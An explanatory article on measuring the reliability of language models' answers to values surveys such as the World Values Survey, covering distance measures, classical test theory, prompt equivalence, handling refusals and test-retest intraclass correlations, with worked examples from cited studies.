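# Measuring the reliability of language-model survey answers and splitting their variance across prompt variants

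## What a survey score of a language model is, and what reliability means

Social scientists have spent decades writing questionnaires about what people in different countries believe and value. Since about 2023, researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the answers with those of human populations. The result is usually a single number, the survey-matching score, that measures how close a model's answers are to those of a country or demographic group. Readers tend to take this score as evidence of whose opinions the model reflects.

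A model's answers also change when the substance of the question stays the same. The same prompt can produce a 5 on the first run and a 7 on the second, and rewording the instruction or reversing the list of options can change the answer again. Part of any survey-matching score is therefore measurement error. Psychometrics, the study of tests and questionnaires, has methods for estimating how large that part is, and they can be adapted to language models.

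### From one question to a score

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. One of its questions is "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). Psychometricians call a single survey question or statement an item. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) gave this item to three fairly small models: Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They chose it because answers differ so much between countries. The mean answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States.

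Their prompt began with a persona, a short description of an imagined respondent, for example an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The survey item followed, with an instruction to reply with only one number. Other researchers describe the respondent only in general terms. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) opened with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and then tried nine close variations on that sentence.

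A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one using a method the researcher chooses. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable text. Czolgowski and Iyasele set it to 0.7 and collected 100 answers for each persona. Tao and colleagues set it to 0, which makes the output nearly deterministic, so they did not repeat any prompt. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, recorded the probabilities themselves instead of picking text.

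The next step is to convert the reply into a number. This is easy for the God item because all 31,500 replies in the study contained a whole number between 1 and 10, and a short program took the first one. Items with verbal options need more care. In the happiness item that Tao and colleagues used, 1 stands for "Very happy" and 4 for "Not at all happy", so a higher number means less happiness.

The 100 numbers form a distribution, which gives the share of runs that ended in each answer. The matching human distribution comes from the survey. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, describes how it is usually calculated. Each respondent counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and demographic weights then make the sample more representative of the population.

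To compare the two distributions, Czolgowski and Iyasele used the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that would turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers costs that share times the number of scale points it travels. On a ten-point scale it is

$$W_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{9} |F_{human}(k) - F_{model}(k)|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at $k$ or below. Dividing by 9, the largest possible value, gives a number between 0 and 1. For the American man in his thirties or forties, 37% of the matching human respondents answered 10, while Bielik answered 5 in 90% of runs. The normalized distance was 0.365, or about 3.3 scale points of movement for the average answer.

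Most survey-matching scores average over many items. Durmus and colleagues drew on 2,556 of them and computed, for a model and a country,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \left(1 - JS_q\right)$$

where $JS_q$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance on item $q$, a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. A high average can hide items with almost no resemblance. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, their model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%; 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The general recipe has lasted. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, with human answers to 101 items in 13 combinations of language and country.

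The choice of distance measure can change how closely a model appears to match human answers. Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country, and the American mean is 6.7. If we compare only the means, with both values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the squared difference is about 0.001. But many Americans answer 10 and a smaller group answers 1, and Gemma's average Wasserstein distance from the American personas was 0.293, or 2.6 scale points. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found the same kind of disagreement between measures across 143 items and four models. The mean squared difference and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of the gap between two distributions, correlated at only 0.465.

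He also found that, even with the same model and questions, the way of picking the answer could change the conclusion. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and the software sampled its text, its mean squared difference from the American data was 0.022, about the difference between two Western countries. When the software always took the most probable text, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the furthest apart of the countries he compared.

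### Observed score, true score and error

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, argue that at least three things shape a model's answer to a value question: sampling noise from run to run, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and any cultural signal the model encodes. They write that earlier studies attributed the observed variation to cultural signal without first ruling out the other two.

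Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of measurement error in psychology, starts from the same suspicion. It writes every observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

A model's "true score" is the average score it would get over endless repetitions of the measurement, under conditions that the evaluator regards as interchangeable. The name is a little misleading, because a true score need not reflect a sincere opinion, or any opinion at all. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) objects that classical frameworks were built for people and do not address respondents without stable traits. Under this definition, an evaluator can still estimate a true score for such a respondent, but cannot assume that it represents a trait.

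Errors average out to zero over repetitions and are uncorrelated with true scores, so across a set of models the variances add up: $Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)$. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from the true scores:

$$reliability = \frac{Var(T)}{Var(T) + Var(E)}$$

If the true scores have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8.

We can't observe $T$, so we can't compute reliability directly from this formula. Instead, we can estimate it by measuring each model twice. Two measurements are parallel if every model has the same true score on both, the errors have the same variance on both, and the errors on one are independent of the errors on the other. The two sets of scores then share only $T$, so their covariance is $Var(T)$. Each set has variance $Var(T) + Var(E)$, so their correlation is $Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))$, which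 is the reliability.

Eight invented models, scored twice on a ten-point scale, show the arithmetic:

| Model | True score | First error | First score | Second error | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | +1 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 2 | +1 | 4 |
| D | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| E | 7 | +1 | 8 | +1 | 8 |
| F | 7 | +1 | 8 | −1 | 6 |
| G | 7 | −1 | 6 | +1 | 8 |
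| H | 7 | −1 | 6 | −1 | 6 |

The true scores have a variance of 4, the errors a variance of 1 and each column of observed scores a variance of 5. The covariance between the two observed columns is 4, so they correlate at 0.8. An evaluator would have only those two columns, which are enough to calculate the reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, the low and high groups in the table stay apart on both occasions, but models B and C, whose true scores are identical, swap places.

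### Reliable for whom, and under what conditions

The reliability of a questionnaire depends on which models are compared, because the formula includes the variance of their true scores. Suppose an evaluator gives the same items, with the same error variance of 1, to eight versions of a single model whose true scores have a variance of only 0.25. Reliability falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, only because the true scores are closer together.

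For the same reason, repeatable answers can still produce unreliable scores. Gemma's answer of 7 hardly varied across runs or personas. As a measure of differences among personas, its answers therefore have almost no true variance, and their reliability could be close to zero. Bielik gave low numbers for Chinese personas and moderate to high ones for Slovak and American personas, so there were at least some differences to measure.

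Conditions also matter because they determine which errors can appear. At temperature 0, nearly all run-to-run noise disappears, while any effect of the wording remains. Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled their human respondents 1,000 times to put a confidence interval around each distance, but treated the model's 100 answers as fixed, so their intervals cover only the uncertainty in the human data. That is defensible for a claim about those 100 answers, but a claim about what Bielik tends to answer must also account for the error from new runs and new wordings.

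Validity is a separate matter: whether a score measures what its users say it measures. Low reliability limits it. If the errors are unrelated to some outside criterion $Y$, such as the values a model expresses in ordinary conversations, then

$$corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) \times \sqrt{reliability}$$

An observed score with a reliability of 0.8 cannot correlate above 0.89 with any measure outside the test. At a reliability of 0.2 the limit is 0.45, even if the true score correlates perfectly with the outside measure.

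High reliability does not show that a score measures values, because the true score includes anything that persists, even habits unrelated to values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and a large Mistral model tend to answer at the midpoint of the scale. This tendency may partly explain which groups the models appear to match, since some populations give more extreme answers than others. If it appeared in every run and under every wording, it would count as true-score variance, and the resulting score would be reliable but would partly reflect how people use a rating scale.

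Nguyen and Ahmad note that a model could pass every reliability check they propose while its answers bore no meaningful relation to what the items were designed to measure in people. Durmus and colleagues similarly caution that their own score has limited validity because the survey authors did not design the questions for language models. Reliability comes first only because an unreliable score leaves little to interpret.

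### Three designs and the errors they detect

Lin asks for three kinds of reliability evidence before anyone describes a model in psychological terms. A test-retest design repeats an unchanged prompt and detects error that varies from run to run. A parallel-form design asks the same question in a different wording or format (how the question is laid out) and detects error specific to one version of the prompt. An internal-consistency design compares answers to different items that should measure the same thing and detects error specific to individual items.

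None of them can separate all these errors at once, because whatever an evaluator holds constant is counted in the true score. In the earlier example, the true scores had a variance of 4 and run-to-run error had a variance of 1. If each model also reacts in its own way to each wording, adding a variance of 2, then two runs of one prompt correlate at 6/7, or 0.86, because they share both the true score and the reaction to that wording. Two runs with different wordings share only the true score, so they correlate at 4/7, or 0.57. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who reports only the first counts the wording effect as part of the model's disposition. The second combines wording error and run error, so it doesn't show which is larger. Internal consistency has a similar problem, because a bias towards one option label that affects every item alike makes the items agree more.

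The psychometrician Lee Cronbach helped develop both standard tools for this work. His 1951 article *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* established alpha, still the usual coefficient of internal consistency. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972) set out generalizability theory in full. The theory replaces the single error term $E$ with several, one for each condition that could have been different, and estimates them together from one set of data.

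## Deciding what is measured and which prompts count as equivalent

Before collecting data for any of the three designs, an evaluator has to decide what the scores should distinguish, which prompts count as versions of the same question, how to convert replies into numbers, and what to do when a model refuses to answer.

### Model, persona or country

In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever the evaluator wants the scores to tell apart. Some survey studies compare models in their default state, with no persona in the prompt. Others compare the personas that one model plays, such as Bielik's Slovak and Chinese personas. Others treat a model like a country, pooling its answers into one distribution and looking for the national population with the closest match.

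The same answers can be reliable for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another. Suppose an evaluator gives the God item to several models, and each model answers once without a persona and once as each of ten personas. The models' true scores have a variance of 0.25, the personas' true scores within any one model have a variance of 9, and every answer has an independent error with a variance of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a given persona shifts every model's true score by the same amount.

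| Object of measurement | Score | True variance | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in their default state | One answer without a persona | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Personas played by one model | One answer per persona | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Models treated like countries | Mean of ten persona answers | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

The 0.90 figure is right for the personas, but an evaluator who reported it as "the reliability of the questionnaire" would badly misstate the reliability for the models. Real models do not all shift in the same way, so the figure for personas would also differ from model to model.

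*Stick to your role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in real data. The researchers gave 21 models a 40-item questionnaire about ten personal values, such as tradition and benevolence, after short simulated chats on topics like chess or grammar. They calculated two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is the correlation between the rankings of personas on one value after two different chats. Ipsative stability is the correlation between one respondent's rankings of the ten values after two different chats. The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 when it played 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction. Without a persona, its ipsative stability was 0.84.

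Those two figures come from different answers, but a further experiment calculated both coefficients for the role-played characters. As the chats grew from 3 messages to 43, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, while ipsative stability stayed high. Kovač and colleagues attribute this to a drift towards one neutral profile. Longer chats made it harder to distinguish Gandalf from the other characters by their answers, but no harder to tell which values came first.

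When the object of measurement is a whole population, disagreement among the simulated respondents is part of the result. A country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 can still be measured reliably. The measurement error is how much the whole distribution would change with a new set of runs or an equivalent prompt.

To compare a model with a country, Lin also asks for measurement invariance, which reliability cannot establish. Invariance means that the items relate to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups. Without it, a gap between the model's mean and the country's mean might reflect only how each uses the scale. Lin does not require invariance for comparing one model's answers across prompt variants, which is a question of robustness.

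### Which prompts ask the same question

A claim about how a model answers questions on religion has to hold for any prompt that asks the same thing, so the evaluator needs to say which prompts those are.

A workable test of equivalence is whether a person who understood both versions of a prompt would have a reason to answer them differently. Reordering the options passes this test because, although it sometimes changes people's answers, it gives them no reason to change them. Each answer to one version also needs an exact counterpart in the other. Messing (2026) sets narrower limits in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, where all variants keep the same task, output format and mode of reasoning.

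| Change | Example | Does it preserve the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How important is God in your life?" becomes "How much does God matter in your life?" | Usually, but someone should check each one |
| Option labels | A, B, C becomes 1, 2, 3 | Yes, if the labels don't suggest a ranking of their own |
| Option order | "Very happy" moves from first to last | Yes, once the evaluator recodes the answers |
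| Instruction | "Select one option" gains a sample answer | Not if the addition points to an option |
| Persona text | "An American man" becomes "a Texan man" | No, because it adds a fact about the respondent |
| Language | English becomes Polish | Only if the translation is close and the claim covers both languages |
| Conversation history | A chat about chess comes before the item | Yes, unless the chat gives a reason to answer differently |

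Prompts that change the response scale don't count as equivalent. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes software that varies questionnaire prompts automatically and can remove the middle category, which forces an undecided respondent to pick a side. In the researchers' earlier experiments with nine models, 67% of the models chose the middle category significantly more often when a five-point scale offered one. If an evaluator counted that shift as prompt noise, the models would look less stable than they are. Reversing the options, by contrast, leaves every answer available. When the researchers moved one option to the end of the list, Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than 20 times as often, which is measurement error.

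An instruction can also change the question in a less obvious way, for example by including a sample answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested a template that showed the desired layout with a made-up question and the sample answer "C". With this template, C was the most probable label for the largest Llama 2 chat model on about 85% of opinion questions, compared with 32.1% under an instruction without an example.

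Language is harder to classify because its role depends on the research question. A researcher testing whether preferences survive superficial changes may treat translation as another change of format. But someone studying cultural alignment may want to know whether a model answers differently in Polish and in English, and averaging over the two languages would hide any difference.

Conversation history includes earlier questions from the same questionnaire. Kreutner and colleagues simulated 7,530 respondents to an American election survey and asked for their feelings towards 16 social groups. Some prompts contained all 16 questions, while others put each question in a new conversation. With Llama-3.3-70B, the single prompt brought the answers of demographic subgroups about 8% closer to the human data. Neither layout is obviously wrong, since human respondents also see one question after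 another, but an evaluator has to choose one or vary the layout deliberately.

Researchers should decide what they are measuring and which prompts count as equivalent before they look at the model's answers. Otherwise they might drop a paraphrase because the model answered it differently, and the remaining prompts would agree only because of that selection. Lin recommends that experts first compare the meaning of the two versions, and that a trial then show that they work alike. A trial with human respondents avoids circularity because it doesn't use the model's answers to judge equivalence. If people answer a paraphrase the same way as the original but a model doesn't, Lin notes that the difference can mean the model is retrieving a well-known questionnaire item from its training data.

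### Fixed and random facets

In generalizability theory, a facet is any condition that could have been different. Wording is usually a random facet, because the five or ten paraphrases in a study stand for many others that someone could have written, and the evaluator wants a conclusion that covers those too. The wording effect in the earlier example had a variance of 2. Averaging over four wordings would reduce that to 0.5, and averaging over more would reduce it further.

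Messing treats temperature as a fixed facet because the researcher picks settings such as 0 and 0.7 on purpose rather than sampling them from a larger set. Results apply only to those settings, and adding more settings does not average the effect away. Messing therefore recommends reporting each result together with how much it depends on a fixed choice.

Treating wording as random assumes that the paraphrases resemble a fair sample of the possible ones. Messing had a language model write his paraphrases, and he warns that they are probably more alike than ones written by several researchers would be. He therefore regards his estimates of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound.

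### Reading the answer

An evaluator can turn a model's output into a choice by letting the model write freely and classifying the text afterwards, or by restricting the reply to the listed options. The evaluator can also ignore the reply and compare the probabilities of the option labels as the first token (a word or piece of a word). Many early survey studies used this last method because it takes little compute and needs no repeated runs.

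In 2024 Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's most probable first token matched what it then wrote. They gave six chat models 414 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, with the options in ten random orders. The first token and the text disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model. The rate fell to 13.3% for the largest. The first token was often not an answer, because some replies opened with "Sure" and others with a refusal. In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less than the first tokens when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) reported that written answers were also more stable under a wider range of changes, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens and text usually agreed.

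These models are now old, and the mismatch was smaller in larger ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the mismatch means some apparent sensitivity to prompts could come from how researchers read the answers.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured variation across prompts comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on a science test ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model instead judged whether the written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Among four open models, this change in scoring raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, so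 the models ranked in much the same order whichever template was used.

That is strong evidence about tests with correct answers, but it only partly applies to attitude items. A test score doesn't change when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, but on a happiness item, a switch from "Very happy" to "Not at all happy" is the instability an evaluator wants to detect. Even on tests, better scoring did not remove all the variation. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to a set of difficult science questions, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. Misread answers also can't explain all the variation in survey data, since every reply to the God item contained a usable number.

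For opinion items, evaluators should separately check how accurately they identify the option chosen in each reply. Wang and colleagues found that simple text matching agreed with human labels only 55% of the time, while a classifier trained on labelled replies agreed 99% of the time. An evaluator who used the text matcher would record many misread replies as changes of opinion.

Kreutner and colleagues compared eight ways of obtaining answers from ten open models, using about 32 million simulated responses. They advise against using token probabilities and suggest trying restricted replies first. But they judged the methods by how closely the answers matched human ones, and a method can improve that match without making a model's answers more consistent. Restricting replies can also hide that a model would have declined to answer.

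### Refusals are missing data

A model that refuses an item in all 100 runs is perfectly consistent, but its refusals don't give a position on the scale. If the software codes each refusal as a 0 or a midpoint, the item will have zero variance and look like the most reliable in the questionnaire.

Partial refusal causes errors that are harder to notice. Suppose a model answers 8 whenever it answers, but refuses in half of its runs, and the software records each refusal as a 5. The mean is 6.5. If a slightly different instruction cuts refusals to 10%, the mean rises to 7.7, and the model appears to have changed its view even though every answer it gave was an 8.

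In the study by Wang and colleagues, refusals became rarer for most models as the instruction grew stricter. Refusal rates reached 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model and stayed below 10% for the largest.

The safest rule is to record a refusal as missing and report the refusal rate separately for each model, item and prompt variant. Refusals cluster on sensitive topics, so the remaining answers may not be typical, and dropping refusals without reporting them would hide this. The evaluator can bound the effect by replacing every refusal with the lowest possible answer and then with the highest. In the example with 50% refusals, the mean could lie anywhere from 4.5 to 9, too wide a range to place the model near any particular country. Any composite measure that needs a refused item, such as a position on a map of cultural values, is also incomplete.

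If the human survey offered "Don't know" or "Refused" and kept those responses in the data, the evaluator can keep them as a separate category in both the human and the model data. A model's tendency to refuse may also be stable, in which case it should have its own reliability estimate, with each run scored as answered or refused.

### Does a change of context count as error?

Researchers disagree about how to treat changes in a model's answers when the situation around the question changes. Some treat the model as having preferences of its own and most variation as noise around them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main evidence for this view before disputing it. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome a value and treats leftover inconsistencies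 as random. The preferences were coherent, more so in larger models, and persisted when the questions were translated or rephrased and when the options were relabeled. Kerche and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million comparisons of places and got the same choice 97% of the time when they swapped the two options.

Kovač and colleagues accept that some changes are unwanted, but argue that models can also be compared on how susceptible they are to context. They reason that a persona should change a model's answers but a chat about chess should not. The same model families tended to be more stable whether they played Tolkien's characters or real people, which suggests that susceptibility is a lasting difference between models. However, the models generated each chat afresh, so the correlations mix the effect of the topic with chance features of the individual conversation. Separating the two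 would take several chats on each topic.

Trhlik and colleagues go further and deny that a model's answers reflect one set of preferences plus error. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. The models made these choices either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. A model's choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons between two contexts, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Claude was the most sensitive to context of the five. Paraphrasing the prompt and changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

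The direction of the shifts is the best evidence against treating them as noise. On the more subjective traits, all five models moved towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script, and towards the Global North when the question stood alone. Independent random errors would not move all five models in the same direction. In a second experiment on 50 outcomes, the broad ordering of categories stayed the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

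A systematic shift can count as error or as part of the true score, depending on the claim. If an evaluator tests a model only on news articles but claims that it favours certain countries in general, the shift caused by the news task is error, because it would change with another task. If the claim is only about a news-writing assistant, the same shift is part of the true score. Much of the dispute is therefore about how widely a claim should apply, which experiments cannot settle.

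Whether two prompts are equivalent depends on whether a person would have a reason to answer them differently. A person writing for Reddit has some reason to pick a different country from a person writing a school essay, because the audiences differ, so these prompts do not count as equivalent. A model that also picks different countries may be fitting its text to the genre. A chat about grammar gives nobody a reason to care less about tradition, so a shift after such a chat is much closer to ordinary measurement error. Both kinds of context belong in a separate facet from paraphrases, since pooling all three would make a model look far more sensitive to wording than it is.

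An evaluator who wants to describe a model in general has to sample contexts and count the variation in answers across them as error. For a narrower claim, the evaluator can fix one context and name it. Asking the question with no added context is not a neutral middle option, since in Trhlik and colleagues' data it put every model closer to the Global North than that model's average across contexts.

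## Repeating the same prompt: test-retest reliability

Once an evaluator has decided which prompts are equivalent, the simplest reliability study is to repeat one of them unchanged. This does not measure error caused by changes in wording or format.

### How to run a retest

The evaluator first fixes the full prompt, the exact model version and the decoding settings, such as temperature. Lin recommends using a provider's API, the interface for other programs. Chat websites usually don't let users choose the version or temperature, and their memory features can carry information from one conversation into the next.

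The evaluator then gives the complete questionnaire, calculates the score and starts again in a new conversation. In a single conversation, the first set of answers would be part of the prompt for the second, and the model could copy them. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or a stopping rule based on a target precision.

Some research software stores replies and returns the stored copy when the same prompt comes in again, which can make a model's answers look more consistent than they are. Lin advises switching this off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Switching it off is better because an identifier changes the prompt. Reusing one random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, can also make answers look too consistent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) therefore used a new seed for every call in *Plausible but Not Valid*,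 their study of simulated survey respondents.

Finally, the evaluator repeats the whole batch of runs on a later date, with the same prompt, settings and version name.

### Where the differences come from

Even with an unchanged prompt, answers can differ for several reasons. The most familiar is random sampling at temperatures above 0.

Another source of variation is numerical nondeterminism. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's servers may process a prompt alongside different requests each time, which can change the order of the additions. The discrepancies are tiny, but they can change the answer when two options are almost equally probable.

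Providers can also update a model, or the system around it, without changing its name. Lin considers these silent updates the greatest threat to reproducibility. Comparing runs under different conditions helps to separate the three sources:

| Comparison | Temperature | Possible sources of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the same day | 0 | Numerical nondeterminism |
| Runs on the same day | The study's setting, such as 0.7 | Sampling and numerical nondeterminism |
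| Batches of runs on different dates | The study's setting | Both of these, plus silent updates |

The last comparison needs several runs on each date. Suppose 20 runs average 5.0 in March and 20 average 6.0 in April, with a standard deviation of 1 in each month. The standard error of the difference is √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32, so a one-point change is more than three standard errors and suggests an update. A single run in each month would not be enough, because two runs from the same month would often differ by a point anyway.

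Whether an update counts as error depends on the claim, as it does with a change of context. For a claim about one dated version, the evaluator should discard the runs made after the update. A claim about "ChatGPT" over a year covers several versions, and the differences between them can be large. *Feedback Forensics*, a 2025 toolkit for measuring AI personality, found differences between models of the same family in traits such as how often they end with a follow-up question.

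The full design is not always possible. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not set a temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, which rules out the first row of the table for that model. They also lost access to four models between two waves of data collection because the hosting service had retired them or kept limiting requests.

### Perfect agreement at temperature zero

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable text. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 51% to the answer 5 and 49% to the answer 7. Apart from rare numerical effects, 100 runs at temperature 0 will all give 5. At temperature 1, where the software samples answers according to the model's probabilities, two runs would agree about half the time.

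A second model that gives 5 a probability of 99% would also give the same answer every time at temperature 0. The retest can't distinguish the two models, although a slight change to the prompt could easily move the first model's answer to 7. Perfect agreement at temperature 0 is therefore very weak evidence that a model has a stable disposition.

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how much variation such agreement can hide. The researchers tested 29 models on two personality questionnaires with a total of 71 items, each answered on a five-point scale. They set the temperature to 0 except in their experiments on reasoning. They presented the items one at a time within a conversation, in 250 shuffled orders. Answers to the same item still varied, with standard deviations above 0.3 points even in large models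 with more than 400 billion parameters. Repeating one fixed order at temperature 0 would have hidden nearly all of that variation.

They suggest that current models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour. That conclusion goes beyond their data, because reliability also depends on how much the models' true scores differ. With an error of 0.3 points, reliability is 0.92 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.5 if they have a standard deviation of 0.3. The study also changed the question order, so its results reflect sensitivity to context more than pure retest error.

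### Three measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of pairs of runs in which a model gives the same answer to the same item. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. If every model answered 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, two runs would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even though the answers would contain no information about differences between models.

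The retest correlation is the correlation across models between first-run and second-run scores. Chance matches do not raise it, but it does not detect changes that affect all models equally. If three models score 2, 4 and 6 on one date and 3, 5 and 7 on another, the correlation is 1 even though every score has changed. The correlation also requires the evaluator to label one run as the first, which is arbitrary when the runs are interchangeable.

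The one-way intraclass correlation, or ICC, avoids both problems:

$$ICC = \frac{MSB - MSW}{MSB + (k-1)MSW}$$

Here $k$ is the number of runs per model. $MSW$, the mean square within models, is the variance of each model's scores across its runs, averaged over the models. $MSB$, the mean square between models, is $k$ times the variance of the models' mean scores. Both use the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of values.

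Suppose model A scores 4 and 6, while model B scores 8 and 8. The variances within the models are 2 and 0, so $MSW$ is their mean, 1. The model means are 5 and 8, which have a variance of 4.5. Each model has two scores, so $MSB$ is 2 × 4.5, or 9. The ICC is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8.

The formula works because $MSW$ estimates the error variance, while $MSB$ estimates the error variance plus $k$ times the true variance. In the example, the estimated true variance is therefore (9 − 1)/2 = 4, and the reliability of one run is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, as before. For the three models whose scores all rose by a point, the ICC is 0.88 instead of 1.

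Published summary statistics are sometimes enough to calculate an ICC. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) reports scores on a self-report measure of ADHD for five models, each playing a default persona in about 50 separate conversations:

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.1 | 1.24 |
| Gemini | 15.0 | 2.83 |
| Grok | 12.4 | 3.53 |
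| DeepSeek | 7.94 | 6.28 |

With 50 runs per model, $MSB$ is about 748 and $MSW$ about 12.4, so the ICC for a single run is 0.54. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and $MSW$ averages over very different error variances. DeepSeek's was about 50 times Claude's, so a single run measures Claude much more precisely than DeepSeek. An evaluator should report each model's standard deviation alongside the ICC.

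Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė applied the ICC to personas. They gave each model the profiles of 30 real Lithuanian employees and repeated a set of workplace questionnaires 20 times. The ICC, averaged over the questionnaires' scales, ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across 31 models, with a median of 0.87. They concluded that one run per persona was enough for their main study. The figures apply only to differences between personas, not between the models' default answers.

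The personas were unrealistic even though their answers were repeatable. In the main study, a simple classifier could distinguish every model's answers from the human employees' answers, with near-perfect accuracy for the typical model.

### When every answer is the same

A correlation divides the covariance of two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations. If every model answers 5 in every run, exact agreement is 100%, but the correlation is undefined because the covariance and both standard deviations are 0. The ICC is also undefined, because $MSB$ and $MSW$ are both 0.

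Statistical software often returns a missing value in such cases. If the evaluator then averages the remaining coefficients, the most consistent items drop out of the result unnoticed.

A single stray answer can be just as misleading. Suppose ten models each answer an item twice, giving 19 answers of 5 and one of 4. Exact agreement is 90%, but $MSB$ and $MSW$ are both 0.05, so the ICC is 0. An evaluator who saw only the ICC might call the models erratic, even though they almost always gave the same answer.

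Models often give the same answer every time. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and had them complete a clinical questionnaire 50 times in separate conversations. All 50 answers were identical in 30% of item-condition combinations. If each persona always gives the same answer to an item, the item's ICC is 1 when that answer differs between personas and undefined when all personas give the same answer. The consistent scores were also higher than the published scores for the same cases.

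### Single answers and averages

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) collected 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires at a temperature of 1, with one item per request. Some statements appeared more than once, so the data included a small retest.

Three items from anxiety questionnaires appeared twice with identical prompts, giving 139 usable pairs of answers. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the pairs, but their correlation was only .550. Another 35 statements appeared in two different questionnaires with the same response scale. The researchers averaged each model's standardized answers to these statements separately for each appearance, and the two averages correlated at .915.

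Averaging explains much of the gap. If single answers have a variance of 1, a correlation of .550 means that about 0.55 of that variance is stable and 0.45 is random error. Averaging 35 answers with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.45/35, or about 0.013. If the stable part were the same for all 35 statements, the averages would correlate at 0.55/0.563, or about 0.98.

The actual figure is lower, probably in part because some of the stable differences between models are specific to individual statements. One model may consistently agree with a statement about worry and another with a statement about friendship, and averaging shrinks these differences too. The instructions around the 35 statements could also differ between questionnaires, so this was not a retest of identical prompts. The .550 comes from only three items, which may not be typical of the 35.

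Human ratings from the same study show the effect of averaging more cleanly. Three psychology students rated how far each of about 300 items concerned a person's inner life. The reliability was 0.700 for a single student's ratings and 0.875 for the average of all three.

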